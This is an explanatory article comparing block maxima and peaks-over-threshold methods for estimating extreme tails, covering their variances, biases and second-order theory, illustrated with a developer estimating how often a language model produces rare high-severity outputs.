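# Block maxima and peaks over threshold: how their variance, bias and data use compare

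## Two ways to estimate a tail from its largest values

Extreme value analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events rarer than any in the available data. Hydrologists use it for floods and insurers for large claims, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models. Its two standard methods are block maxima (BM), which splits a sample into blocks and keeps the largest value of each, and peaks over threshold (POT), which keeps every value above a high threshold. Both then fit a curve to these values and extrapolate it past the largest observation.

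The curve is needed because a sample may contain none of the rare events of interest. Suppose a developer runs a language model on 3,000 prompts, a grader scores each output for severity, and the developer worries about scores so high that they occur once in 100,000 outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that n independent samples contain, on average, np events of probability p. Here np is 0.03, so the developer has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one such output. If none appear, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence, a hundred times the rate in question.

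Larger samples shift this limit but do not remove it. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model before its release. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and still did not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Most evaluations are far smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. To estimate behaviour at deployment scale, they extrapolate from the ten highest scores in the evaluation.

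### The two procedures

Write n for the sample size, k for the number of values a method keeps, and r = n/k. Block maxima works as follows.

1. Choose a block size r and cut the sample, in its original order, into k blocks of r successive observations. Drop any incomplete block at the end.
2. Keep the largest value of each block and discard the rest.
3. Fit a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the k maxima.
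4. Convert the fitted distribution, which describes the maximum of r observations, into a statement about a single observation.

Peaks over threshold selects by height alone.

1. Choose k and take the (k + 1)th largest observation as the threshold t. (An analyst can also fix t in advance and let k fall where it may.)
2. Keep the k observations above t and subtract t from each.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto (GP) distribution to these k excesses.
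4. Multiply the fitted tail probability by k/n, the share of the sample that lies above t.

BM is the older method. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How Long Should a Block Be?*, credit Emil Gumbel, who summarised his ideas in a 1958 book, with promoting it for engineering work. POT grew out of hydrology around 1970. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, then presented a general method for inference about an upper tail, under a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy.

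Twelve made-up scores show how the selections differ. Let r = 3, so that k = 4. The fifth largest score, 54, becomes the POT threshold.

| Block | Scores | BM keeps | POT keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 47, 22 | 47 | nothing |
| 2 | 88, 93, 40 | 93 | 88, 93 |
| 3 | 35, 18, 29 | 35 | nothing |
| 4 | 61, 54, 76 | 76 | 61, 76 |

BM fits its curve to 35, 47, 76 and 93, while POT fits its curve to the excesses 7, 22, 34 and 39. BM leaves out 88, the second highest score in the sample, because it is in the same block as 93, but includes 35, only the eighth highest, because it is the highest in its block. If 88 and 18 had changed places, BM would have included 88 and left out 35. POT would have used the same four scores, because the order of the scores doesn't affect it.

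If the developer's n = 3,000 scores are independent, BM can use the maximum of each of 150 blocks of 20, while peaks over threshold can use the 150 largest scores, with the 151st largest as the threshold. In both cases k = 150 and r = 20. On average, about 96 of the 150 blocks contain at least one of the 150 largest scores, so BM omits about 54 of those scores and uses about 54 lower ones instead.

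### The limiting distributions and the index γ

Let F(x) be the probability that one observation is at most x. The maximum of r independent observations is at most x only when all r of them are, which has probability F(x)^r. As r grows the maximum drifts upward, so theorists subtract a location b and divide by a scale a, both of which depend on r. If the rescaled maximum then settles down to any non-degenerate distribution at all, that distribution has to be a GEV distribution. For large r, the probability that a block maximum is at most x is therefore approximately

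G(x) = exp{ −[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ) }, wherever 1 + γ(x − b)/a > 0.

When γ = 0 the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − b)/a] }.

The result for thresholds concerns the excess y = x − t of an observation that lies above t. As t rises towards the top of the distribution, the probability that the excess is at most y approaches the GP distribution

H(y) = 1 − (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), for y > 0 and 1 + γy/σ > 0,

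or 1 − exp(−y/σ) when γ = 0. The scale σ depends on the threshold.

The same γ appears in both formulas. Bücher and Zhou (2018) explain in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* that the two limit conditions are equivalent, so a distribution that satisfies one also satisfies the other. We can take the location b to be the level that a single observation exceeds with probability 1/r, and a is then the value of σ at that level. With blocks of 20, b is the level that one score in 20 exceeds, and the 151st largest of 3,000 scores estimates that level. The two fits therefore estimate nearly the same three numbers from different data.

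The extreme value index γ, which some authors write as ξ, describes how quickly the tail thins out. When γ is positive, the tail is heavy and the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−1/γ). Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has γ = 1/ν. Exponential-type tails, including that of the normal distribution, have γ = 0. A negative γ means that the tail has an upper limit, which in the GP formula lies σ/|γ| above the threshold; the uniform distribution has γ = −1. A severity score capped at 100 cannot have a positive γ, though a fit to 150 noisy values may well give a positive estimate.

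### From a fit to a high quantile

A high quantile is the level x_p that a single observation exceeds with a given small probability p. Solving the fitted distributions for it gives

BM: x_p ≈ b + a[(rp)^(−γ) − 1]/γ

POT: x_p ≈ t + σ[(np/k)^(−γ) − 1]/γ

with estimates in place of the unknown parameters. The factor r enters the BM formula because the maximum of r observations has about r times the chance of a single observation of passing a very high level. Since r = n/k, the two brackets are identical. When γ = 0 each bracket, divided by γ, becomes the natural logarithm of 1/(rp).

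For the developer's once-in-100,000 score, rp = 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002. If γ = 0, the required level is 8.5 scale units above the threshold. With the same γ, the level that one score in 3,000 exceeds, roughly where the highest observed score should be, is 5 units above the threshold. But if γ = 0.2, the once-in-100,000 level is 22.5 units above the threshold, and if γ = −0.2, it is only 4.1. A modest error in γ therefore changes the estimated level several-fold. Bücher and Zhou note that the error in γ typically dominates the error in high quantiles and tail probabilities, which is why so much of the literature compares the two methods by how well they estimate γ.

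A safety evaluation will often need the calculation in reverse, because the developer already knows which score counts as unacceptable and wants its frequency. For a level x above the threshold, the POT fit gives

p ≈ (k/n)[1 + γ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/γ).

BM gives the same expression with 1/r, b and a in place of k/n, t and σ.

### Three ways to fit the curve

Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. As Dombry and Ferreira (2017) acknowledge in *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method*, ML for block maxima assumes that the maxima follow a GEV distribution exactly, although with finite blocks they follow it only approximately. The standard large-sample theory for ML requires γ above −1/2.

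Probability weighted moments (PWM) chooses the parameters so that rank-weighted averages of the data match those of the fitted distribution. *Estimation of the generalized extreme-value distribution by the method of probability-weighted moments* (Hosking, Wallis and Wood) derives the version for block maxima and reports low variance and no severe bias in both small and large samples. The corresponding large-sample theory requires γ below 1/2. For POT, let P be the average of the excesses and Q the average after multiplying each excess by the fraction of the k excesses that are larger. The estimate of γ is then 1 − 1/(P/(2Q) − 1), in the form used in *On the Block Maxima Method in Extreme Value Theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2015). For example, the excesses 39, 34, 22 and 7 give P = 25.5, Q = 6.19 and γ ≈ 0.06.

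The Hill estimator is a POT method that applies only when γ is positive. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the threshold t. For the twelve scores, this is the average of ln(93/54), ln(88/54), ln(76/54) and ln(61/54), which is 0.37. The corresponding formula for a high quantile is t × (k/(np))^γ. The estimator is simple, but adding ten points to every score changes the estimate, which is awkward when the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

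The gap between 0.06 and 0.37, both computed from the same four numbers, is mostly a sign that four numbers are too few. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, suggest using at least about 20 exceedances for any fit, however large the full sample.

### Variance, bias and the choice of k

An estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance measures how much the estimate would change if the developer drew a fresh 3,000 outputs. For both methods it is roughly proportional to 1/k, so raising k from 150 to 600 roughly halves the standard deviation.

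Bias is the average error over many such repetitions. It arises here because the GEV and GP formulas describe a limit that a real analysis doesn't reach. To get 600 values from 3,000 scores, the developer has to shrink the blocks to 5 outputs or lower the threshold until a fifth of all outputs exceed it. Many of the added values are then ordinary outputs, which the limiting formula may describe poorly. With k = 30, each block has 100 outputs, or only the top 1% of outputs exceed the threshold. The formula should fit better there, but the standard deviation is more than twice that at k = 150.

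The formula becomes accurate much faster for some distributions than for others, and theorists summarise the speed with a second-order parameter. The normal distribution is a well-known slow case. Its limiting γ is zero, but Belzile and Davison point out that a GP fit to normal data gives a negative γ at any practical threshold. Such a fit implies an upper limit that the normal distribution does not have. It may still extrapolate well over a moderate distance, so whether the bias matters depends on how far into the tail the target lies.

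Theory requires k to grow without bound while k/n shrinks to zero. Bücher and Zhou call these conditions useless for choosing k in practice, and they are right, because any k between 30 and 600 could belong to a sequence that satisfies them.

### Why peaks over threshold looks like the obvious winner

In the table of twelve scores, POT takes the highest values, while BM misses some of them and takes lower ones instead. Ferreira and de Haan give this as the reason POT seems to make better use of the information, and Bücher and Zhou describe a general consensus among researchers that POT is more efficient. Neves and Xu (2025) write in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* that statisticians came to regard BM as wasteful of data and that POT became central to the field.

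A method that keeps higher values does not necessarily estimate the extreme value index γ more precisely. When both methods keep the same number of values, k, block maxima has the smaller theoretical variance under both maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments, while peaks over threshold has the smaller theoretical bias. When each method uses its own best k, the ranking depends on the estimator. Over the range of tails they studied, Dombry and Ferreira found that peaks over threshold did better under maximum likelihood and that block maxima mostly did better under probability-weighted moments.

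The distribution of the data also matters. Bücher and Zhou give two extreme cases. Observations from a Fréchet distribution, which is a GEV distribution with positive γ, follow the BM formula with blocks of size one, so BM can use the entire sample without bias. Observations from a Pareto distribution follow the POT formula from the smallest value up, so POT has that advantage instead. Real scores will match neither case exactly, and 3,000 scores may not be enough to tell which is closer.

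The choice of method also depends on the quantity the analyst wants. A return level is the level that the maximum of a block exceeds with a given probability, such as the flood height that a river passes in one year out of a hundred. When successive observations depend on one another, BM estimates return levels directly and POT estimates high quantiles directly, but each needs an extra step to estimate the other quantity. If an archive holds only a river's yearly maxima, the analyst has to use BM. A developer with 3,000 independent scores faces neither difficulty and can use either method, so the choice depends on their variance and bias.

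## Variance when both methods keep the same number of values

BM estimates the extreme value index γ with a smaller variance than POT when both keep the same number of values, k, even though BM leaves out about a third of the developer's 150 highest scores.

### How many of the highest scores block maxima misses

A block's maximum is among the 150 highest scores exactly when the block contains at least one of those scores. Because the scores are independent, every arrangement of them in the blocks is equally likely. A given block of 20 therefore contains none of the top 150 with probability

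(2850/3000) × (2849/2999) × … × (2831/2981) ≈ 0.357.

On average, about 96 of the 150 blocks (150 × 0.643) contain at least one of the 150 highest values, and the maxima of the other 54 or so are lower. These proportions hardly depend on the sample. As the blocks grow, the probability that a block contains none of the k highest values approaches 1/e, so BM keeps about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the k highest values.

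BM rarely loses the very highest scores. Oorschot and Zhou (2020), in *All block maxima method for estimating the extreme value index*, count the possible blocks of r scores in which the ith largest score is the maximum. There are C(n − i, r − 1) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score appears in C(n − 1, r − 1) blocks in total, so its chance of being a block maximum is C(n − i, r − 1) / C(n − 1, r − 1). For the developer's sample, this chance is 73% for the 50th largest score, 38% for the 150th and 14% for the 300th. BM loses about 7 of the top 50. About 18 of the 54 replacements rank below 300th, and the lowest of the 150 maxima typically ranks around 700th.

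### Asymptotic variances

In large samples, each estimator of γ follows an approximately normal distribution with variance V/k. The asymptotic variance V depends on γ, on the method and on how the analyst fits the curve. Ferreira and de Haan compared V for probability weighted moments (PWM) over values of γ from −1 up to 1/2, and BM had the lower variance throughout. Dombry and Ferreira added maximum likelihood (ML), and BM again had the lower variance. All four combinations can be compared for γ between −1/2 and 1/2, and BM with ML had the lowest variance wherever its theory applies.

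The lower end of that range comes from ML and the upper end from PWM. When γ is negative, the fitted distribution has an upper bound that moves with its parameters, and at γ = −1/2 or below, the likelihood is too irregular near that bound for the usual ML theory. Hosking, Wallis and Wood (1984), in *Estimation of the generalized extreme-value distribution*, point out that the variance of the GEV distribution becomes infinite as γ reaches 1/2, so the error of PWM no longer shrinks at the usual rate. Bücher and Zhou note that the estimates still converge to the true value over a wider range, with γ above −1 for ML and below 1 for PWM. Outside the narrower range, the normal approximation and the V/k formula no longer hold. The developer's capped scores rule out a positive γ, so the PWM limit is not a problem there, but the ML limit could be.

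Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) proved in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* that the asymptotic variance for POT with ML is V = (1 + γ)² for any γ above −1/2. Lecture notes from *STOR 834* (2025), a University of North Carolina course, derive the same expression from the information matrix of the GP distribution. This matrix describes how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their true values, and its inverse gives the variances and covariances of the ML estimates.

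The corresponding calculation for BM starts from the GEV information matrix, which Dombry and Ferreira give in an appendix. As γ approaches zero, with the scale set to 1, its entries approach these values:

| | Shape γ | Location b | Scale a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape γ | 2.424 | 0.412 | 0.332 |
| Location b | 0.412 | 1 | −0.423 |
| Scale a | 0.332 | −0.423 | 1.824 |

Inverting the matrix gives V = 0.477 for the shape under BM, compared with (1 + 0)² = 1 under POT. So at γ = 0 and equal k, the ML estimate of the shape has about 2.1 times as much variance under POT as under BM.

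The two matrices also show that most of the difference comes from having to estimate the other parameters along with γ. If the analyst knew every parameter except γ, V would be 1/2.424 = 0.41 for BM and 0.5 for POT. Estimating the location and scale as well raises V only to 0.48 for BM, but estimating the scale doubles it to 1 for POT. A heavier tail and a larger scale both produce larger excesses, so their effects are hard to separate with POT, and the estimates of γ and the scale have a correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.26 for BM. The maxima fall below the location b as well as above it, and the lower ones help to fix the location and scale separately from the shape.

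Similar calculations give V for other values of γ. The BM figures for PWM below come from a table by Hosking and colleagues, who write the shape parameter with the opposite sign. The POT figures for PWM come from calculating the estimator's variance for data that follow a GP distribution exactly, which gives (1 − γ)(2 − γ)²(1 − γ + 2γ²)/[(1 − 2γ)(3 − 2γ)].

| γ | BM with ML | POT with ML | BM with PWM | POT with PWM |
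|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 1.46 |

BM has a lower variance than POT in every row when both are fitted with ML or both with PWM, but not always when their estimators differ. At γ = 0.4, BM with PWM has V = 2.91, higher than the 1.96 of POT with ML.

If γ = 0 and k = 150, the standard deviation of the ML estimate of γ is about 0.056 for BM and 0.082 for POT. The developer cares more about the level that one score in 100,000 exceeds, which here lies 8.5 scale units above the threshold. Carrying the full covariance matrices through the high-quantile formula gives a standard deviation for this level of about 2.0 scale units for BM and 2.4 for POT. The relative gap is smaller than for γ because POT's errors in shape and scale tend to go in opposite directions and partly cancel. Ferreira and de Haan also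 found that BM always had the lower variance for high quantiles under PWM. The uncertainty is large with either method, since two standard deviations are about half the distance from the threshold to the level.

These figures are large-sample approximations, and ML needs more data than PWM before they hold. Hosking and colleagues drew samples directly from GEV distributions, so their maxima followed the GEV exactly. With γ = 0 and 15 maxima, the ML estimates of the shape had a standard deviation of 0.34, nearly twice the 0.18 that V implies, while the PWM estimates had 0.20 against a predicted 0.19. With 50 maxima, the standard deviation for ML was 0.12 against a predicted 0.10, and PWM matched its prediction of 0.11. The ML formula should therefore be reasonably close at k = 150, but with 20 or 30 blocks ML may not have the lower variance.

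### The heavy-tailed case in full

The comparison is simplest when the tail is heavy and the analyst uses models with fewer parameters. For BM, we can fix the lower limit of the GEV distribution at zero. This leaves the two-parameter Fréchet distribution, under which a block maximum M is at most x with probability

exp[−(x/s)^(−1/γ)], for x > 0,

where s is a scale. For POT, the matching assumption is that an observation above the threshold t exceeds x with probability (x/t)^(−1/γ). This is the model behind the Hill estimator.

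Taking logarithms turns both into familiar problems. Under the POT model, ln(X/t) exceeds y with probability exp(−y/γ), so it has an exponential distribution with mean γ. Under the BM model, ln M is at most y with probability

exp{−exp[−(y − ln s)/γ]}.

This is a Gumbel distribution (a GEV distribution with shape parameter zero) with location ln s and scale γ. Both methods now estimate a scale γ, one from k exponential values and the other from k Gumbel values.

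The exponential case takes one line. Each log-ratio has variance γ², and the Hill estimator averages k of them, so its variance is γ²/k.

For the Gumbel case we need the information in one log-maximum about its location and scale. Multiplying each entry by γ² to remove the units gives:

- 1 for the location;
- π²/6 + (1 − c)² for the scale, where c ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant;
- −(1 − c) for the entry that links the two.

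Because the analyst has to estimate the location too, some of the information about the scale is lost. The loss is the square of the linking entry divided by the location entry, which is (1 − c)². What remains is exactly π²/6, so the variance of the estimated γ is

(6/π²)γ²/k ≈ 0.608γ²/k.

Bücher and Segers (2015), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for the Fréchet distribution based on block maxima*, obtain the equivalent result for α = 1/γ. Their estimate of α has asymptotic variance (6/π²)α², and converting from α to γ multiplies this by 1/α⁴, which gives (6/π²)γ² again. They also prove that the formula holds for maxima that follow the Fréchet distribution only approximately, including maxima from many kinds of dependent time series. Oorschot and Zhou compare the two constants for the same k, which are γ² for the Hill estimator and 0.608γ² for disjoint blocks.

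The Gumbel values are more informative because of their lower tail. Far above the location, the Gumbel density falls at the same exponential rate as the density of the log-ratios. Below the location it falls much faster, and the probability of a log-maximum more than 2γ below the location is only about 1 in 1,600. How far the lowest maxima fall below the location is therefore strong evidence about γ, even though some of them are the low values that make BM look wasteful.

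The Hill variance is π²/6, or about 1.645, times the BM variance. The Hill estimator therefore needs about 1.645 times as many values to reach the same variance, so the developer would need 247 exceedances to match 150 maxima.

Hydrologists had found nearly the same number decades earlier. *A particular comparison of annual maxima and partial duration series methods* (Cunnane, 1973) compared estimates of the flood that a river exceeds once in T years on average. For T above about 10, a partial duration series (the values above a threshold) gave a smaller variance than N annual maxima only if it contained at least 1.65N values. Ferreira and de Haan describe this as a comparison of ML estimates with γ = 0. With γ fixed at zero, the annual maxima follow a Gumbel distribution and the excesses follow an exponential one, so no logarithms are needed. When T is large, the estimated flood depends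 mainly on the scale, so the ratio of the two variances is close to π²/6.

The two-parameter constants are not comparable with those from the full GEV and GP fits. At γ = 0.2, the Hill estimator has V = 0.04 and the Fréchet fit 0.024, whereas full ML fits have 1.44 for POT and 0.64 for BM. Most of the 16-fold difference between the Hill estimator and the full GEV fit comes from the simpler model, so comparing the two would make POT look much better than BM. The simpler model needs a positive γ, so it does not suit the developer's capped scores. For those scores, the relevant ratio of POT to BM variance comes from the full fits and is about 2 rather than 1.645.

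### Why an equal k is not an equal use of the data

One block maximum and one exceedance don't represent the same amount of data, so a comparison at equal k is uneven. To find 150 maxima, the developer has to compare all 3,000 scores within their blocks, and each maximum is also an upper bound on 19 other scores. Even a maximum of 35 in a sample that reaches 93 is informative, because every other score in its block is no higher. POT with k = 150 uses the other 2,850 scores only to establish that they lie below the threshold. Dropping 54 of the top 150 scores therefore doesn't by itself make BM wasteful, and its lower variance at k = 150 doesn't prove that it makes better use of the sample.

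POT can also use more than 150 exceedances. At γ = 0, about 315 would give it the same variance under ML as BM with 150 blocks. The developer can get these from the same outputs by lowering the threshold so that the top 10.5% of scores exceed it instead of the top 5%. This threshold is not obviously too low compared with BM, since some of the 150 maxima rank well below 315th.

In principle, BM can also keep more values by using shorter blocks. Blocks of 10 would give the developer 300 maxima and halve the variance. Bias limits how far either method can raise k, and the limit may differ between them. Ferreira and de Haan found that the k with the smallest total error is generally larger for POT. Dombry and Ferreira found the same, and take it as theoretical support for the old view that POT makes better use of the data.

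Comparing the methods at equal k is more meaningful in practice when something outside the statistics fixes the number of values. A hydrologist with N years of records has N annual maxima and cannot easily use blocks shorter than a year, because floods are seasonal. Cunnane found that, for return periods above about 10 years, the annual maxima give lower variance than the N largest floods on record. Nothing comparable fixes k for 3,000 independent model outputs. The developer chose blocks of 20, which gives 150 maxima, but keeping 150 exceedances is no more natural than keeping 247 or 315.

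## Bias from the limiting approximations

The GEV and GP formulas are only approximate for blocks of 20 or a threshold at the top 5%, so estimates of γ scatter around a value slightly different from γ. Collecting more scores at the same block size or threshold does not correct this bias, and the asymptotic variances do not include it because they describe only the scatter.

For decades, most theory for BM ignored this error. Ferreira and de Haan remark that researchers usually took the GEV fit for granted, and Bücher and Zhou cite the standard work on PWM as an example. There were exceptions, and the published version of *A Horse Race between the Block Maxima Method and the Peak–over–Threshold Approach* (2021) mentions early results in a 1989 book by Reiss. Explicit bias formulas for the two standard BM estimators came later, from Ferreira and de Haan for PWM and from Dombry and Ferreira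 for ML. Theorists had worked out the bias of POT estimators well before that. Any older comparison that drew its maxima from an exact GEV distribution gave BM a bias of zero by construction.

### Two descriptions of the same tail

Taking logarithms turns the GEV formula for F(x)^r into a statement about a single observation:

−ln F(x) ≈ (1/r)[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ).

The GP formula gives

1 − F(x) ≈ (k/n)[1 + γ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/γ).

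The right-hand sides have the same form, but the left-hand sides are different quantities. A series expansion connects them:

−ln F = (1 − F) + (1 − F)²/2 + (1 − F)³/3 + …

Far out in the tail, 1 − F is tiny, so the squared term hardly matters and the two formulas nearly agree. At any finite level they differ by a proportion of about (1 − F)/2. At the level that one observation in r exceeds, this is 1/(2r), or 2.5% for the developer's blocks of 20. At the once-in-100,000 level it is only 5 parts in a million. The difference is larger at lower levels, reaching 14% near the 700th highest score, which is about where the lowest block maximum falls.

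The percentage difference changes with the level, which bends the curve, and part of that bend shifts the estimate of γ. If the percentage were the same at every level, the location and scale parameters could account for the difference.

### Pareto and Fréchet data

The POT approximation is exact for Pareto scores, with F(x) = 1 − x^(−1/γ) for x above 1, because the excesses over any threshold t follow a GP distribution with scale γt.

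For BM, let w = r·x^(−1/γ), the average number of observations per block that exceed x. The probability that the block maximum is at most x is

(1 − w/r)^r ≈ e^(−w)(1 − w²/(2r)),

while the limiting formula gives e^(−w). The error is of order 1/r and falls mainly on the low maxima. With r = 20 and w = 1, the true probability is 0.358 and the limit gives 0.368. With w = 3, the true probability is 3.9% and the limit gives 5.0%. Pareto data therefore produce fewer low maxima than the limiting distribution predicts, and a short lower tail looks like a larger γ.

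A formula due to Smith (1987), which Belzile and Davison use to build their simulations, shows how much larger. With f for the density, it takes the derivative of −F ln F/f at the location of the maxima as the shape parameter. The resulting GEV distribution is closer to the true distribution of the maximum than the one with the limiting γ. Statisticians call it a penultimate approximation. For Pareto data the formula gives a shape of about

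γ + (1 − γ)/(2r).

If γ = 0.25 and r = 20, this is 0.269.

Fréchet data reverse the situation, making BM exact at every block size. Here F(x) = exp(−x^(−1/γ)), so F(x)^r = exp(−r·x^(−1/γ)), which is again Fréchet, with scale r^γ. POT now has the error, because 1 − F is smaller than the pure power x^(−1/γ) by a proportion that shrinks as x rises. The penultimate shape for thresholds is the derivative of (1 − F)/f, which here is about γ − (1 − γ)/(2r), or 0.231 in the same example.

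*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) notes that maximum likelihood estimates tend to lie closer to these finite-level shapes than to the limiting γ, and that the value being estimated changes with the block size or threshold.

### The second-order conditions

Few distributions are exactly Pareto or Fréchet, so theorists need a general measure of how quickly each approximation improves. *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (2025) describes a second-order condition as the standard tool for controlling this error. The condition uses two functions:

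- U(t) is the level that a single observation exceeds with probability 1/t, so 1 − F = 1/t there.
- V(t) is the level at which −ln F = 1/t. The maximum of t observations stays below it with probability 1/e, or 37%.

The limit theorem for POT is equivalent to the statement that [U(tx) − U(t)]/a(t) approaches (x^γ − 1)/γ as t grows, for a suitable scale function a(t). The second-order condition describes what remains after subtracting this limit:

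{[U(tx) − U(t)]/a(t) − (x^γ − 1)/γ} / A_POT(t) → H(x),

where

H(x) = ∫₁ˣ s^(γ−1) ∫₁ˢ u^(ρ−1) du ds.

The function A_POT(t) shrinks to zero without changing sign in the tail, and behaves roughly like t^(ρ_POT), where the second-order parameter ρ_POT is zero or negative. The condition for BM has the same form, but uses V instead of U and has its own scale function, A_BM(t) and ρ_BM.

To a first approximation, A(r) is the penultimate shape minus the limiting γ. For Pareto data, A_POT is zero and A_BM(r) = (1 − γ)/(2r). The parameter ρ determines how much larger blocks or a higher threshold reduce the error. Doubling r halves the error if ρ = −1 and reduces it by 29% if ρ = −1/2. If ρ = 0, the error falls more slowly than any power of r. When an approximation improves faster than every power of r, or is exact, Bücher and Zhou set ρ to −∞.

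Drees, de Haan and Li (2003), in *On large deviation for extremes*, worked out how the two conditions are related. The definitions imply V(t) = U(1/(1 − e^(−1/t))), and

1/(1 − e^(−1/t)) = t + 1/2 + 1/(12t) − …

So V(t) is approximately U(t + 1/2), and the entire difference between the two approximations comes from this shift of one half. In Bücher and Zhou's scaling, the result amounts to

A_BM(t) ≈ A_POT(t) + (1 − γ)/(2t).

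The added term is of order 1/t, which corresponds to ρ = −1. The relation between the two parameters follows by comparing it with the error already present:

- If ρ_POT is above −1, the POT error shrinks more slowly than 1/t and swamps the added term. Then ρ_BM = ρ_POT.
- If ρ_POT is below −1, the added term outlasts the POT error, and ρ_BM = −1.
- By the same argument in reverse, if ρ_BM is below −1, then ρ_POT = −1.

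If both parameters are −1, the rates agree but A_BM and A_POT can still differ in size.

Exceptions occur when the leading terms vanish, as the added term does at γ = 1. A Pareto distribution with γ = 1 has V(t) = t + 1/2 + 1/(12t) − …, the location parameter absorbs the constant 1/2, and ρ_BM is −2 instead of −1. The Cauchy distribution also has γ = 1, and its ρ_BM and ρ_POT are both −2. The terms can also cancel when ρ_POT = −1, as they do for Fréchet data, where A_POT(t) is about −(1 − γ)/(2t). Drees, de Haan and Li warn that in such cases V may not satisfy a second-order condition.

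### What this means for common distributions

Bücher and Zhou list the parameters for many standard models, including these.

| Distribution | γ | ρ_POT | ρ_BM | Which approximation improves faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | γ | −∞ | −1 | POT |
| Exponential | 0 | −∞ | −1 | POT |
| Student t, ν ≠ 1 | 1/ν | −2/ν | max(−2/ν, −1) | POT if ν < 2, otherwise neither |
| Burr | 1/(λτ) | −1/λ | max(−1/λ, −1) | POT if λ < 1, otherwise neither |
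| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Weibull, β ≠ 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Fréchet | 1/α | −1 | −∞ | BM |
| GEV | γ | −1 | −∞ | BM |

The Burr distribution has tail probability [η/(η + x^τ)]^λ. The Weibull distribution's own shape parameter is β, and the Fréchet distribution's tail exponent is α. The entries of −1 assume that γ is not 1.

The developer could hardly tell from 3,000 scores whether their tail is closer to the GP or the GEV form. At the level that 5% of outputs exceed, the two forms differ by 2.5%, but the number of outputs above that fixed level varies by about 8% between samples of 3,000.

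For the distributions in the middle of the table, most of the error is common to both methods. Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom has γ = 0.25, but its penultimate shape at the top 5% is only 0.11 for POT and 0.13 for BM. Both methods will tend to make this tail look much lighter than it is, and switching between them changes the penultimate shape by only about 0.02.

The normal distribution is worse because its ρ is zero. Its limiting shape is 0, but the penultimate shape for POT is −0.20 at the top 5%, −0.13 at the top 1% and still −0.04 at the top millionth. For BM with blocks of 20 it is −0.17. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) shows that the approximation error for the maximum of n normal observations shrinks like 1/ln n with the limiting shape and like 1/(ln n)² with the penultimate shape, which is faster but still slow.

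This bias can substantially distort a safety estimate. If the developer's scores are normal, the GP distribution with the same mean and variance as the true excesses over the top-5% level has shape −0.13. It puts the once-in-100,000 score at 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with the true 4.26. The difference in score is small, but the GP distribution gives a score of 4.26 a frequency of about 1 in 430,000, which understates the risk by a factor of more than four. Because the calculation uses the true mean and variance, all of this error is bias and none comes from sampling.

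Belzile and Davison object that second-order theory has limited practical value, since it requires the unknown distribution and cannot supply the bias in a finite sample. This is a fair objection to using ρ to correct a particular estimate. Checking whether estimates change with the block size or threshold is more practical. The theory is still useful for comparing estimators, because it shows how much a given departure from the limit affects each one.

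### Bias when both methods keep the same number of values

For both methods and both ways of fitting, the bias in the estimate of γ is approximately A(n/k) × B. The multiplier B depends on the estimator, γ and ρ. For POT with ML, the lecture notes *Interpretation of Second-Order Asymptotic Results* give

B = (1 + γ)/[(1 − ρ)(1 + γ − ρ)].

The BM multipliers are longer expressions, which Dombry and Ferreira give for ML and Ferreira and de Haan for PWM. At γ = 0 the formulas produce these values:

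| ρ | BM with ML | POT with ML | BM with PWM | POT with PWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/2 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The comparison in the literature covers γ between −1/2 and 1/2 and ρ from −1 to 0, assuming the same function A for both methods. Here POT has the smaller absolute bias with either ML or PWM, except at ρ = 0, where the two methods' biases are equal. Ferreira and de Haan report this equality for PWM, and it follows from the formulas for ML.

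The low maxima that help reduce the variance of BM also increase its bias when ρ is negative, because the departure from the limit is then larger at lower levels. When ρ = 0, the departure is practically the same at all the levels involved, so all four estimators have the same error.

For example, suppose that γ = 0, ρ = −1/2 and A(20) = 0.1. With k = 150 and ML, the bias is 0.071 for BM and 0.044 for POT. The standard deviations from the variance comparison were 0.056 for BM and 0.082 for POT, so BM's bias is larger than its standard deviation, while POT's is about half its standard deviation.

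With exponential scores, POT has no bias at any threshold, and BM has less bias than in the case above. With blocks of 20, A_BM is 0.025 and the ML bias is about 0.017, less than a third of the standard deviation. With blocks of 5, the bias rises to about 0.07 while the standard deviation falls to 0.028. With scores from a Gumbel distribution, BM has no bias, and POT with ML has a bias of only −0.006 at k = 150. So POT is less biased on the distribution that suits BM than BM is on the distribution that suits POT.

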